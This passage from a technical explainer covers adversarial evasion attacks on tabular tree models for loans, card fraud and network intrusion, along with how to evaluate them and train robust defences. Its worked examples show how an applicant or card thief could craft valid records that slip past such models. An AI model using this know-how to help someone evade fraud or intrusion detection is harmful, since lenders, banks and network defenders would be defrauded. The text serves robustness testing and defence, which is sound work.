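The tester also has to choose which feature to recalculate. If an attack lowers the instalment to 399, recalculating the instalment from the loan erases the change. Recalculating the loan from the instalment gives about 12,013. Rounding that down to 12,000 and updating the instalment gives 398.57, which is valid and still below 400.

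If the exact formula is unknown, the attack can use a prediction instead. Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models to estimate four features of the patient data from the other features, and updated those four during the attack. An estimate can fall on the wrong side of a threshold. If a regression model predicted an instalment of 402 for a loan of 12,000, the search would miss the applicant's evasion. If it predicted 398 for a loan of 12,500, the search would report an evasion that doesn't exist, because the real instalment is 415.18. The method also can't handle features that depend on each other circularly.

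Penalties, as in MoEvA2, let a search cross invalid records, which can help when the valid records are far apart. They work poorly for exact formulas. With a tolerance of half a penny, the valid instalments for a loan of 12,000 span only 0.01 around 398.57, so a random instalment between 0 and 1,600 would be valid about once in 160,000 tries. It therefore makes sense to recalculate features that have a formula and use penalties for inequalities and if-then rules. Whatever the method, the tester should check the final record against all the rules and score it again.

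### Gradient attacks through a surrogate

Gradient attacks are attractive because they are fast. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on neural networks, CAPGD was 75 times as fast as MoEvA2. An earlier version, C-PGD, subtracts penalties for broken rules from the quantity the attack tries to increase, then follows the gradient of the result. CAPGD adds an adjustable step size, momentum from the previous step, a second start from a random point, and repair at every step.

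Neither can attack a tree ensemble directly, because the penalties have a gradient but the trees' score does not. The gradient would guide the attack toward valid records but not toward a different decision. Simonetto and colleagues left C-PGD out of their random-forest tests for this reason. Such an attack can target trees only through a surrogate neural network.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested this approach, though with a different gradient attack. It respected the mutable features and valid ranges, and on the patient data it also used the regression repairs. The attacker had separate data from the same source and submitted each altered record to the trees only once. The ranges below cover four kinds of tree ensemble:

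| Dataset | Features chosen at random | Features chosen by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 3% to 14% | 20% to 86% |
| Intensive-care patients | 8% to 21% | 16% to 49% |
| Video transmissions | About 50% | About 50% |

Almost every altered Twitter record fooled the surrogate, so the low figures for random features come from poor transfer to the trees. Choosing features by importance helped because the attacker measured importance with a tree model, so the attack changed features that trees tend to use rather than features that matter only to the neural network.

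These results are closer to a constrained surrogate attack on trees than the earlier results on intrusion detectors. They don't show that the records were valid, though, because Itzhakev and colleagues checked whether the records looked unusual, not whether they satisfied a full set of rules. A failed transfer is also weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may just have been a poor copy.

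### Choosing a search

| Situation | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions with few possible values | Uniform-cost search | Misses values that are not on the grid |
| Scores available, known prices | Universal Greedy with compound actions | Can get stuck on a plateau |
| Scores available, many linked features | MoEvA2, with repair for exact formulas | Needs thousands of queries and depends on chance |
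| Only decisions available | HopSkipJump or Boundary Attack, with repair during the search | Changes many features and may need over 100,000 queries |
| Similar data but almost no queries | Gradient attack on a surrogate | Success depends on transfer |
| Quick first check | A2PM | Does not know the formulas |

These methods miss different evasions, so a tester can run several and count a record as evaded if any of them succeeds. A tester with full access to the trees can also use their thresholds as the grid, which removes the risk of stepping over a narrow interval.

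### Signs of a failed search

The most obvious warning that a search may be failing is that it finds no evasions. In Silva and colleagues' tests, the ZOO attack found no evasions of the CatBoost detector, and its records were at zero distance from the originals. ZOO relies on estimated gradients, which are usually zero for a tree model. A tester can catch this kind of failure by running the search on a small model with a known answer, such as the loan model, where it should find an evasion for 750.

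Results that vary with the random seed suggest that the search stopped too early, but a search can also stop too early when its results are consistent. When Simonetto and colleagues attacked a botnet detector with a combination of CAPGD and MoEvA2, the detector's accuracy after 100 generations was 94.0%, plus or minus 0.2 points across seeds. After 200 generations it was 24.1%, plus or minus 6.1, and after 1,000 it was zero. The tester should therefore change the seed and also increase the number of generations until the attack's success rate stops rising.

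A search has also failed if it succeeds more often under tighter limits, because an attacker with more money or freedom can make every change available to a more limited one. Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy with alternatives, one of which, based on A* search, evaded the IEEE-CIS models on 55.6% of payments with a budget of $30 but only 53.5% with no limit. In Silva and colleagues' tests, Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of decisions when it had to reach the "harmless" class but only 9.4% when any wrong class would do. The tester can correct part of the error by adding every evasion found under the tighter limits to the results for the looser ones.

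## Comparing attack success with and without the constraints

Simonetto and colleagues define a constrained attack as one limited to records that lie inside a norm ball and satisfy the rules. An unconstrained attack with the same ball can use all of those records and many more. So if both attacks are exact, adding the rules can lower the success rate but cannot raise it. If the attacks use an inexact search, the measured rate can rise, because the unconstrained search may miss evasions that exist.

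A real attacker is limited by a cost budget rather than a radius, and some of the records within that budget lie outside the ball. An unconstrained norm test can therefore overestimate or underestimate attack success. The table shows this for the loan applicant, with a radius of 0.1 on min-max scaled features and a budget of 1,000.

| | Original test | Lender verifies home ownership | No borrower in the data has more than 4 defaults |
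|---|---|---|---|
| Any evasion in the ball? | Yes | Yes | No |
| A valid evasion in the ball? | No | No | No |
| A valid evasion for 1,000 or less? | Yes, for 750 | No | Yes, for 750 |

In the original test, the unconstrained attack correctly reports that the applicant can evade the model, but the record it finds is invalid because it contains 0.49 of a past default. No valid record in the ball evades the model, since the lowest score among them is +0.1. The applicant's valid evasion costs 750 and lies outside the ball because it changes her home ownership. The unconstrained attack therefore raises a false alarm if the lender verifies ownership, and it misses an evasion she can afford if the data stop at 4 defaults.

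A radius of 1 covers every record within the data's limits, so it would include the 750 evasion. But an unconstrained attack would then succeed against any model that accepts at least one of those records.

### The bias from filtering afterwards

Post-hoc filtering is a simple way to add the constraints to an unconstrained test. The tester runs the attack, discards the invalid results and counts the rest. This count can greatly underestimate how often an attack could succeed with valid records, because the attack did not apply the constraints during its search.

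Suppose a second applicant has the same record as the first but owns her home. Her nearest evasion lowers the instalment to 399 and raises her income to 50,000, at an L-infinity distance of 0.041. It breaks the instalment formula, so the tester discards it and counts no valid evasion. But if she borrowed 12,000 and stated the same income, she would also score −0.3, and that record is valid and only 0.050 away.

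Filtering can also change the denominator of a success rate. Suppose an attack on 100 records produces 10 valid results, and 8 of those evade the model. The success rate is 80% of the valid results but only 8% of the records attacked, and a lender or bank needs the second figure.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) attacked a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset. They filtered out altered records that broke domain rules, such as which services and connection flags each network protocol allows. Up to 80.3% of an attack's altered records were invalid. They also submitted the altered records to other models and measured the attacks' success, which they call severity, before and after filtering.

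With the constraints applied, the severity of DeepFool against a random forest fell from 48.5% to 4.3%. The severity of the Carlini & Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, fell only from 39.2% to 31.4%. The forest was the same in both cases, so the gap reflects how many records from each attack happened to pass the filter. Against a nearest-neighbour model, one attack's severity rose from 35.4% to 44.1%, which discarding records can cause only if it also shrinks the denominator.

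Grini and colleagues conclude that counting invalid records greatly overstates real vulnerability. But their figures after filtering out those records may understate it, because they did not run an attack that kept protocol, service and flag consistent from the start.

### Four versions of the same attack

Zeng and colleagues measured the difference between filtering and repair on four public datasets:

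| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | None |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | One-hot columns, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, one-hot loan term |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One-hot columns, ranges |

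They ran each attack in up to four versions:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack can use any record in the norm ball.
- **Filtered:** the tester discards the invalid results of the unconstrained attack.
- **Repaired:** after every step, the program recalculates the instalment or restores each set of one-hot columns to a single category.
- **Repaired and masked:** the attack also leaves immutable features alone.

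In the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran CAPGD, the gradient attack, on a small neural network for ten steps, with a radius of 0.1 on standardised features. They used a tenth of each dataset, held out a fifth of that for testing, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

They counted valid flips, meaning altered records that satisfy the rules and receive a different decision. They also measured PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks a rare class such as fraud. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged records that are fraudulent) against recall (the share of frauds that the model flags) across all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data.

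| Dataset | Measure | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
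| | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Anonymised card fraud | Valid flips | – | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| | PR-AUC | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

The anonymised card data serve as a control because they have no rules, so filtering changes nothing. Their test set contains only about ten frauds, which helps explain why PR-AUC varied so much between seeds.

On Lending Club, a tester who only filtered out invalid records would have found fewer than four valid flips and might have called the model safe. The filtered PR-AUC is misleading in the same way. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, none of the altered records was valid, yet the filtered PR-AUC equals the score without an attack. Zeng and colleagues apparently replaced the discarded records with the originals, so the filtered score mostly measures how well the model performs without an attack.

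### Why the more restricted attacker seems to do better

The higher count with the mask on Lending Club can't be a real advantage, because an attacker without the mask can make every change that an attacker with it can. The repair step enforces the instalment formula but not all the other rules, such as the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. Without the mask, the attack broke some of those other rules, and 22% of its records were invalid.

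An unmasked attacker with a complete repair step could have made at least 2,832 valid flips, so the lower figure is due to a weakness in the attack.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask cuts valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3, and it would also reduce them under exact attacks. The repair was incomplete here too, leaving about 55% of the unmasked records invalid, so 93.7 is probably too low and the mask's effect may be even larger than measured. The unconstrained attack removes 83% of the model's PR-AUC on this dataset, while the repaired and masked attack removes 5%.

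Even the masked attack leaves out changes that a card thief could make. The repair step keeps the category with the highest value, which at a radius of 0.1 is always the original one. None of these tests therefore cover a thief who uses a different type of card or a borrower who chooses a different loan term. The IEEE-CIS result could both overstate the danger from invalid records and miss valid evasions.

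Both measures have limits. A flip can go in either direction, so a legitimate payment that the model newly flags counts as much as a fraud that gets through. PR-AUC also has a minimum value, which is about 0.11 at a default rate of 20% and is reached when every default ranks below every repaid loan. The unconstrained attack had already reached this minimum on Lending Club, so PR-AUC could not show any difference between it and the two repaired attacks.

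### The results for XGBoost

The figures so far come from a neural network. CAPGD needs a gradient, which XGBoost doesn't provide, so Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost with black-box attacks, mainly Square Attack. Square Attack is a random search designed for images. It changes random groups of features within the norm ball and keeps a change if it makes the model's score worse. They ran it without constraints and with filtering, but not with repair or a mask. The table gives PR-AUC for three models, including a mixed model that averages the predictions of the neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression.

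| Dataset | Square Attack | Neural network | XGBoost | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card fraud | Either version | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

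Filtering reverses the whole ranking on IEEE-CIS, where XGBoost moves from last to first. On Lending Club, the mixed model overtakes XGBoost by 0.007. XGBoost stays first on Sparkov, but the other two models swap places.

Neither ranking is a sound basis for a bank to choose a model. The unconstrained ranking is based mostly on records that could not exist. Of the records altered to attack XGBoost, only 3% satisfied the rules on IEEE-CIS and only 24% on Lending Club. The filtered ranking probably reflects performance without an attack, since the neural network's filtered scores are all within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered data.

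Among the models that contain trees, only the mixed model has a repaired and masked result. Its PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS was 0.030, compared with 0.412 for the neural network, although the mixed model had ranked higher under filtering. CAPGD cannot get gradients from XGBoost's share of the mixed score, so this result is weak evidence about XGBoost alone. How well XGBoost withstands a constrained attack on these datasets remains unknown.

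Zeng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on XGBoost as a partial check. On the anonymised card data, PR-AUC fell to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. The two attacks may not have had the same limits, so this gap may not mean that HopSkipJump is much stronger. Zeng and colleagues state a radius of 0.1 for Square Attack but none for HopSkipJump. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that succeeds, however large.

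To compare the two attacks fairly, a tester should measure how far HopSkipJump moved each record and count any move of more than 0.1 as a failure. The attacks' results were much closer on the other two datasets tested. PR-AUC under HopSkipJump was 0.060 on IEEE-CIS (two seeds) and 0.185 on Lending Club (one seed).

### An intrusion detector that scores 73 or 13

Silva and colleagues attacked a tree model, the four-feature CatBoost intrusion detector, with and without constraints. The earlier results were for attacks that tried to make malicious flows look harmless. But the table shows results for attacks on 1,000 flows, where any change in the predicted class counted as a success.

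| Attack | Predictions changed without constraints | Predictions changed with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% |

Constraints roughly halved HopSkipJump's success, but A2PM, which is designed for tabular data, did better than any of the unconstrained attacks. An unconstrained attacker could also have used every record A2PM produced, so the unconstrained attacks must have missed some evasions. HopSkipJump's 42.9% success rate with constraints is probably too low as well, because the AURORA tool repaired its records only after the attack had finished.

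AURORA condenses such results into a robustness score:

score = 100 − (S + M + D) / 3

S is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, M is the share of predictions that change, and D is the relative loss of accuracy, all in percent. AURORA reduces S and M when the altered records are invalid or far from the originals, but does not adjust D. Its worst-case score uses the highest value of each.

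| Attacks | S | M | D | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 0.12 | 81.07 | 73 ("robust") |
| Constrained, including A2PM | 84.53 | 89.20 | 88.62 | 13 ("not robust") |

Silva and colleagues present the score of 73 as an example of how a tester can misjudge a model by choosing unsuitable attacks. The formula adds to the problem because, when nearly every altered record is invalid, S and M are close to zero and D can subtract at most 33 points. A model that misclassified every record would then still score about 67, which AURORA also labels "robust".

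AURORA's other score, an average over all the attacks, was 65 for the constrained set. It would have been about 54 without ZOO, which never succeeded. A tester could therefore make a model look safer by adding attacks that don't work.

The distance limit is also too high for this detector. It allows 2 for each of the two categorical features and about 0.03 for the numeric features combined, or 4.03 in total. Changing both the protocol and the connection state gives a distance of 4, so a record with both changes still counts at full weight if its numeric features barely change. The median distance for constrained HopSkipJump was 4.0, which suggests that many of its evasions changed both categorical features.

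AURORA has no rules that link features, so it would accept a UDP flow that ended in a reset, even though resets are a TCP feature. Grini and colleagues' rules would reject that record because they list the flags allowed for each protocol. A test with such rules and a fixed protocol might find an evasion rate far below 89.2%, so the score of 13 may be too harsh.

### Studies that change each feature independently

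Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that an attack with a radius of just 0.01 standard deviations reduced the share of flows their random forest classified correctly from 99.98% to 26.8%. They computed the changes on a neural network using FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and then submitted the altered records to the forest. The neural network itself still classified 95.5% correctly, and they recommend that type of model for live use.

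The attack changed all 30 features, including the flow's ID, ports and timestamp. Raj and colleagues had encoded the IDs as numbers, so a small shift produces a different ID or a number that matches no ID. If most port scans in the data occurred in the same hour, a forest could also learn to recognise them by their timestamps, and a slight change in timestamp might then cause it to misclassify them. The 26.8% is close to the 26.9% of test flows that are benign, so the forest may have labelled nearly every flow benign.

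Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks produce broken packets. Their results support the conclusion that this forest relies on features that tiny shifts can disturb. They do not show whether an attacker could produce those shifts, or which model would be safer against an attacker who could not.

Zaro removed flow IDs, ports and timestamps before training because they can leak the label. When the attack was restricted to 42 features, FGSM changes computed on a neural network had almost no effect on a random forest, which still detected 100.0% of attack flows at a radius of 0.5. The datasets and surrogate networks also differ, so the removed fields may not fully explain the contrast.

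As a control, Zaro also tested random changes of the same size, which other studies could copy. At a radius of 0.5, random changes left one neural network's detection rate at 96.7%, while a gradient attack cut it to 22.0%. If random changes had done as much damage, the result would have suggested that the model was fragile enough to evade without a skilled attacker.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) tested tree models on four security datasets. Its robustness index is a model's average accuracy as the perturbation radius grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. For XGBoost on phishing data, the index was 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. This is good evidence that ZOO is the wrong attack for XGBoost, and that a tester who used only ZOO would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

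Within the same perturbation ball, adding constraints can only remove evasions, so the model's true accuracy against valid attacks could be well above 0.362. It therefore doesn't follow that the reported values are "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty", as Rajhans and Khawarey also call them. An exact unconstrained attack would give a lower bound on accuracy against valid attacks, but Square Attack made only 150 queries per record and may have missed evasions, so 0.362 is not a guaranteed lower bound.

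The gap could be very large for the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarey say each of its 48 features has two or three possible values. A 0/1 feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a radius of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15, too little to reach the other value. If all 48 features were like this, the ball would contain no valid record except the original, and the index under valid attacks would equal the clean accuracy of 0.981.

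An invalid change can still alter the score. Some versions of XGBoost put a threshold at exactly 1, so changing a value from 1 to 0.99 moves it below the threshold. Some features probably take more values than the description suggests, so a tester would need to round the altered records and score them again.

### When repair makes no difference

A high share of invalid records does not always mean that an attack's success rate is wrong. Most of the flows that Zaro's searches altered broke an exact relation between features. When Zaro reran the fixed-step search and recalculated those features after every step, detection at a radius of 0.5 hardly changed:

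| Model | Detection without repair | Detection with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional neural network | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 66.7% | 65.6% |

If Zaro had filtered the records instead, most evasions of the convolutional network would probably have disappeared, and the network would have looked much safer than it was. A tester therefore has to rerun the attack with the rules in place rather than multiply the unconstrained success rate by the share of valid records.

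### What a test report should state

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviews 53 studies against eight practical considerations, among them whether the altered records are feasible and plausible, how efficient the attack is and whether the dataset is suitable. Readers can judge these only if the report gives enough detail. For the loan applicant, most of it fits in a small table:

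| Item | Entry for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Rules | The seven rules, with instalments correct to half a penny |
| Mask | Loan amount, term, income and home ownership can change; the program recalculates the instalment; past defaults are fixed |
| Costs | 0.05 per dollar of loan given up, 1,945 for the longer term, 150 for the income claim, 500 for the ownership claim; all assumed except the interest |
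| Attack and its strength | Exact solver with full access to the trees, one run for each term, both finished |
| Valid success | Evasion found within a budget of 1,000; proof that none exists for 700 |
| Cost distribution | Cheapest evasion 750 |

For a search, the entry on strength should include the number of queries, steps and restarts, and whether the success rate had stopped rising. It should also record whether the attack enforced the constraints during the search or only at the end. If the test uses a norm, the report should include the radius and the scaling, even for attacks that minimise distance.

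An evaluation should report valid success as a share of all the records the attacker started from. It should separately report the share of altered records that satisfy the rules, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do, because a low success rate can mean either that the model withstood the attack or that the attack produced invalid records. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing five figures together: PR-AUC before and after the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of all flips that are valid.

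When there are many applicants, the report should give the share who have a valid evasion at each budget. Two models could both let 40% of rejected applicants through on a budget of 1,000, even if a typical evasion costs 50 for one model and 900 for the other. The first model should worry the lender much more. The report should also list separately, at each budget, the records that the attack left undecided.

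Fraud teams also need a measure that suits rare classes, because if 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.83% accurate. PR-AUC avoids this problem, but the report should state the share of frauds in the test data, since a random ranking's score depends on it. The tester should alter only the fraudulent records, because the attacker has no reason to change other people's payments.

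The report should also give the detection rate at the cut-off the organisation uses, because a measure that averages over all cut-offs can hide poor detection at that one. Zaro trained XGBoost without port scans, then tested it on them. A randomly chosen port scan had about a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign flow. But at a cut-off that flagged 1% of benign flows, the model detected only 10% of the scans.

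## Training a tree model against priced, valid attacks

The simplest defence is to train the model without any feature that the attacker can change, directly or through an action. For the loan model, this means dropping the loan amount, the instalment, income and home ownership. Only past defaults would remain, so the new model would give borrowers with the same default history the same score, whether they asked for 500 or 40,000.

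### The price of removing features

Kireev and colleagues measured how much this defence reduces accuracy. They set every changeable feature to zero in both training and testing, which has the same effect as removing it.

| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy after removal | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (fake accounts) | Account age, likes, retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
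| IEEE-CIS (card payments) | 3 features | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (home loans) | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Any other defence has to be more accurate than this baseline, because removing the features already stops every attack within the threat model. On TwitterBot, a better defence could gain only 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues did not try one. On IEEE-CIS, one of their own defences, training against attackers with a $30 budget, reduced accuracy so much that removing the three features was the better choice.

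### Choosing splits that are hard to cross

Chen and colleagues keep the features but change how the trees choose their splits. They start from the limits that an expert's cost levels place on each feature. For every feature and candidate threshold, the training algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the training records that an attacker could push across the threshold within the limits.
2. Leave all the other records on their own side.
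3. Take the movable records one at a time and put each on the side that makes the split worse.
4. Calculate the gain, meaning how much the split still helps to separate the classes.

The algorithm keeps the split with the highest gain after this worst-case sorting. A common measure of gain uses Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The gain is the impurity before the split minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two sides.

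Suppose the lender has six past borrowers. Those with incomes of 30,000, 47,000 and 49,000 defaulted, and those with 51,000, 60,000 and 70,000 repaid. A borrower who is going to default will spend up to 300 on overstating income. At the earlier price of 150 for each 2,000, this can raise the stated income by up to 4,000. Borrowers who will repay state their true income.

| Threshold | Gain without attack | Borrowers who can cross | Worst-case gain |
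|---|---|---|---|
| 38,500 | 0.10 | None | 0.10 |
| 48,000 | 0.25 | 47,000 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 47,000 and 49,000 | 0.10 |
| 55,500 | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| 65,000 | 0.10 | None | 0.10 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 50,000, which classifies all six borrowers correctly. Once the two borrowers just below it overstate their incomes, it gets only four right. Robust training picks 55,500, which gets five right with or without the attack. It misclassifies the honest borrower who earns 51,000 and repaid.

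There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n movable records, so the algorithm places them greedily instead of trying every combination. An earlier method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues checks only four cases, such as moving every record left or every record right. On four benchmark datasets, the greedy method found a worse case than the earlier method did for 88% to almost 100% of the splits.

### Results on Twitter spam

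Chen and colleagues trained 19 boosted models to detect spam links on Twitter, each with a different set of feature limits. They also trained one ordinary model and three with the earlier method, which gives every feature the same limit. They used an exact solver to find the lowest-cost evasion of each model. The table shows these costs for one family of five models, using the weights given earlier (1, 2, 4 and infinite).

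| Limits (negligible, low, medium, high cost) | Accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 96.96% | 4.10% | 0.064 |
| 0.28, 0.14, 0.07, 0 | 94.38% | 4.25% | 0.043 |
| 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
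| 0.03 for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| 0.05 for every feature | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| 0.10 for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

The most robust model in the family costs 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model, but it raises false alarms on about 2,900 of the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test set, compared with about 630 for the ordinary model. The model with the narrowest limits seems to offer a better trade-off. It costs 9.9 times as much to evade as the ordinary model and raises half as many false alarms as the most robust one.

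Training the models against a stronger attacker, with limits wider than those in the second row, made them easier to evade. Very wide limits probably let so many training records cross every threshold that the worst-case gain no longer separates good splits from bad ones.

Chen and colleagues also report that cost-based limits give more robustness than equal ones, but this holds only for the comparison with the 0.03 model. One of the 19 cost-based models cost more to evade than the 0.03 model under all four sets of cost weights, and it had higher accuracy (97.82%) and fewer false alarms (2.65%). The other two equal-limit models cost more to evade than any of the 19 under every set of weights. Knowing the attacker's costs therefore improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy but did not produce the highest evasion cost.

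Model size could also explain part of the 10.6-fold increase, because the ordinary model has 30 trees with up to 8 levels, while the hardened models have 150 trees with up to 24.

### Training against rewriting rules

A split that is robust on its own can become weak when the tree grows below it. TREANT (Calzavara et al.) addresses this while training against an attacker defined by a list of rewriting rules and a budget.

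For each candidate split, TREANT sorts the training records into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then looks for the two leaf values that minimize the loss under attack, where each record the attacker can move contributes the larger of its two possible errors.

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with seven records, whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A split sends the first three left, but the attacker can move the third to the right.

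| Leaf values | Squared error without attack | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 (ordinary training) | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| −1.5 and 1.6 (TREANT) | 3.39 | 3.70 |

Now suppose the right-hand leaf splits again, on a feature that the attacker cannot change, into leaves of 1 and 2. If the attacker still pushes the third record right, it reaches the leaf of 1 and has an error of 1. Its error is 2.25 if they leave it alone, so they now do that, and the split raises the tree's total error under attack to 3.75. TREANT prevents this by requiring the third record's error on the right to stay at least as large as on the left. The first new leaf then gets a value of 1.5 instead of 1, and the total falls to 3.00.

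These guarantees take a lot of computation. Ordinary training can calculate a leaf value as an average, but TREANT runs a numerical optimisation for every feature and threshold at every node, with constraints that accumulate as the tree grows. Chen and colleagues criticise the amount of computation needed to work through combinations of rules. Calzavara and colleagues reduce it by recording how much of the budget each training record has already used and by testing each attackable feature at most once on any path, but they do not report training times.

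They compared a forest of TREANT trees with two earlier defences, the four-case method and adversarial boosting. Adversarial boosting, introduced by Kantchelian and colleagues, adds damaging altered records to the training data in each round. The attacker had the same budget that each defence was trained against. The table shows ROC AUC, the chance that a random positive record scores higher than a random negative one, at the largest budget.

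| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four-case method | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card customers | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT's advantage was small at low budgets and grew with the attacker's strength. However, the comparison doesn't include an ordinary forest trained without the features the attacker can change. On the wine dataset, the attacker can change only 4 of the 12 features, so a forest trained on the other 8 might have done as well.

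### Retraining a card-fraud model

Feature limits and rewriting rules both act on the columns that the model reads, but a card thief acts on the payment itself. Melo and colleagues therefore attack the raw fields during training:

1. Train a boosted model on unaltered payments.
2. Select some of the frauds in the training data and search for changes to their raw fields that lower the fraud score, within a cost limit.
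3. Recompute the engineered features, estimating those that depend on time.
4. Replace the selected frauds with their altered versions and add more trees to the model.
5. Attack the frauds in a separate validation set, and repeat from step 2 until performance stops improving.

After sampling, the data from a payment network contained about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with ten weeks for training, four for validation and six for testing. Attack costs were set on a scale from 0 to 100. Faking a location cost 4, changing the amount cost up to 26, using a new card number cost 33, and switching to a completely different card cost 49. A cost limit of 30 therefore kept the thief on the same card, while a limit of 65 allowed a switch. Melo and colleagues call these values illustrative.

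The performance measure was the average share of frauds detected across all cut-offs that flag at most 1% of legitimate payments. The ordinary model scored 0.42 without an attack. Moderate attacks lowered its score by about 30%, a loss that the retrained models largely avoided. The most aggressive attacks reduced the ordinary model to random guessing. Without an attack, the retrained models did 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one, which would put them at about 0.39 to 0.40.

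Altering more of the frauds improved robustness faster in the early rounds, but the models ended up about as robust and lost more performance on unaltered payments. Melo and colleagues chose to alter 5% of the frauds. Like Calzavara and colleagues, they did not compare their models with the removal baseline. That baseline would probably do badly here, because the thief's choice of card, amount and time affects most of the engineered features.

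### When only one direction is cheap

Some features are easy for an attacker to raise but hard to lower, or the reverse. A monotone constraint uses this by forcing the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Incer and colleagues applied the idea to malware detection. If extra library imports can never lower the malware score, adding them doesn't help an attacker evade detection.

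The boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM both offer monotonic constraints as a setting. During training, they reject splits that would reverse the required order and keep later splits from undoing it. If an attacker can only raise the constrained features and change nothing else, every record they can reach scores at least as high as the original, and no search is needed to confirm this.

Chen and colleagues object that lowering a feature is often costly but not impossible. In their spam data, raising 20 of the 25 features costs almost nothing, while the cost of lowering them ranges from low to high. A monotone constraint would stop attackers from evading the model by raising these features, but they could still evade it by lowering them.

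The constraint also has to leave the model something to learn from the feature. Applicants can easily overstate their income, so the lender would need a rule that a higher income never lowers the risk score. But a high income is useful to the model because it indicates a lower risk, so the rule would make income almost useless, and the lender might as well remove it.

In card fraud, a thief can get around the constraint because one payment changes several features. The thief can add payments in the last 24 hours but cannot undo earlier ones, so a bank might require that a higher payment count never lowers the fraud score. In the earlier example, though, an extra payment of 20 raised the count from 4 to 5 and also lowered the average payment from 300 to 244. The lower average could still reduce the score. To prevent this, the bank would have to constrain every feature the payment affects,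 in the direction the payment moves it.

### Whether invalid training examples help

Training on an unconstrained attack is simpler, because the defender needs no rules, prices or feature code. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) trained three neural networks this way and concluded that this was sufficient. The table shows the share of risky or malicious records that each network classified correctly under the paper's strongest valid attack, before and after this training.

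| Network | Loans | Phishing | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 13.5% → 70.8% | 8.8% → 56.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
| RLN | 0.1% → 66.1% | 12.3% → 56.2% | 94.0% → 97.1% |
| VIME | 6.6% → 14.7% | 49.2% → 69.7% | 40.8% → 94.0% |

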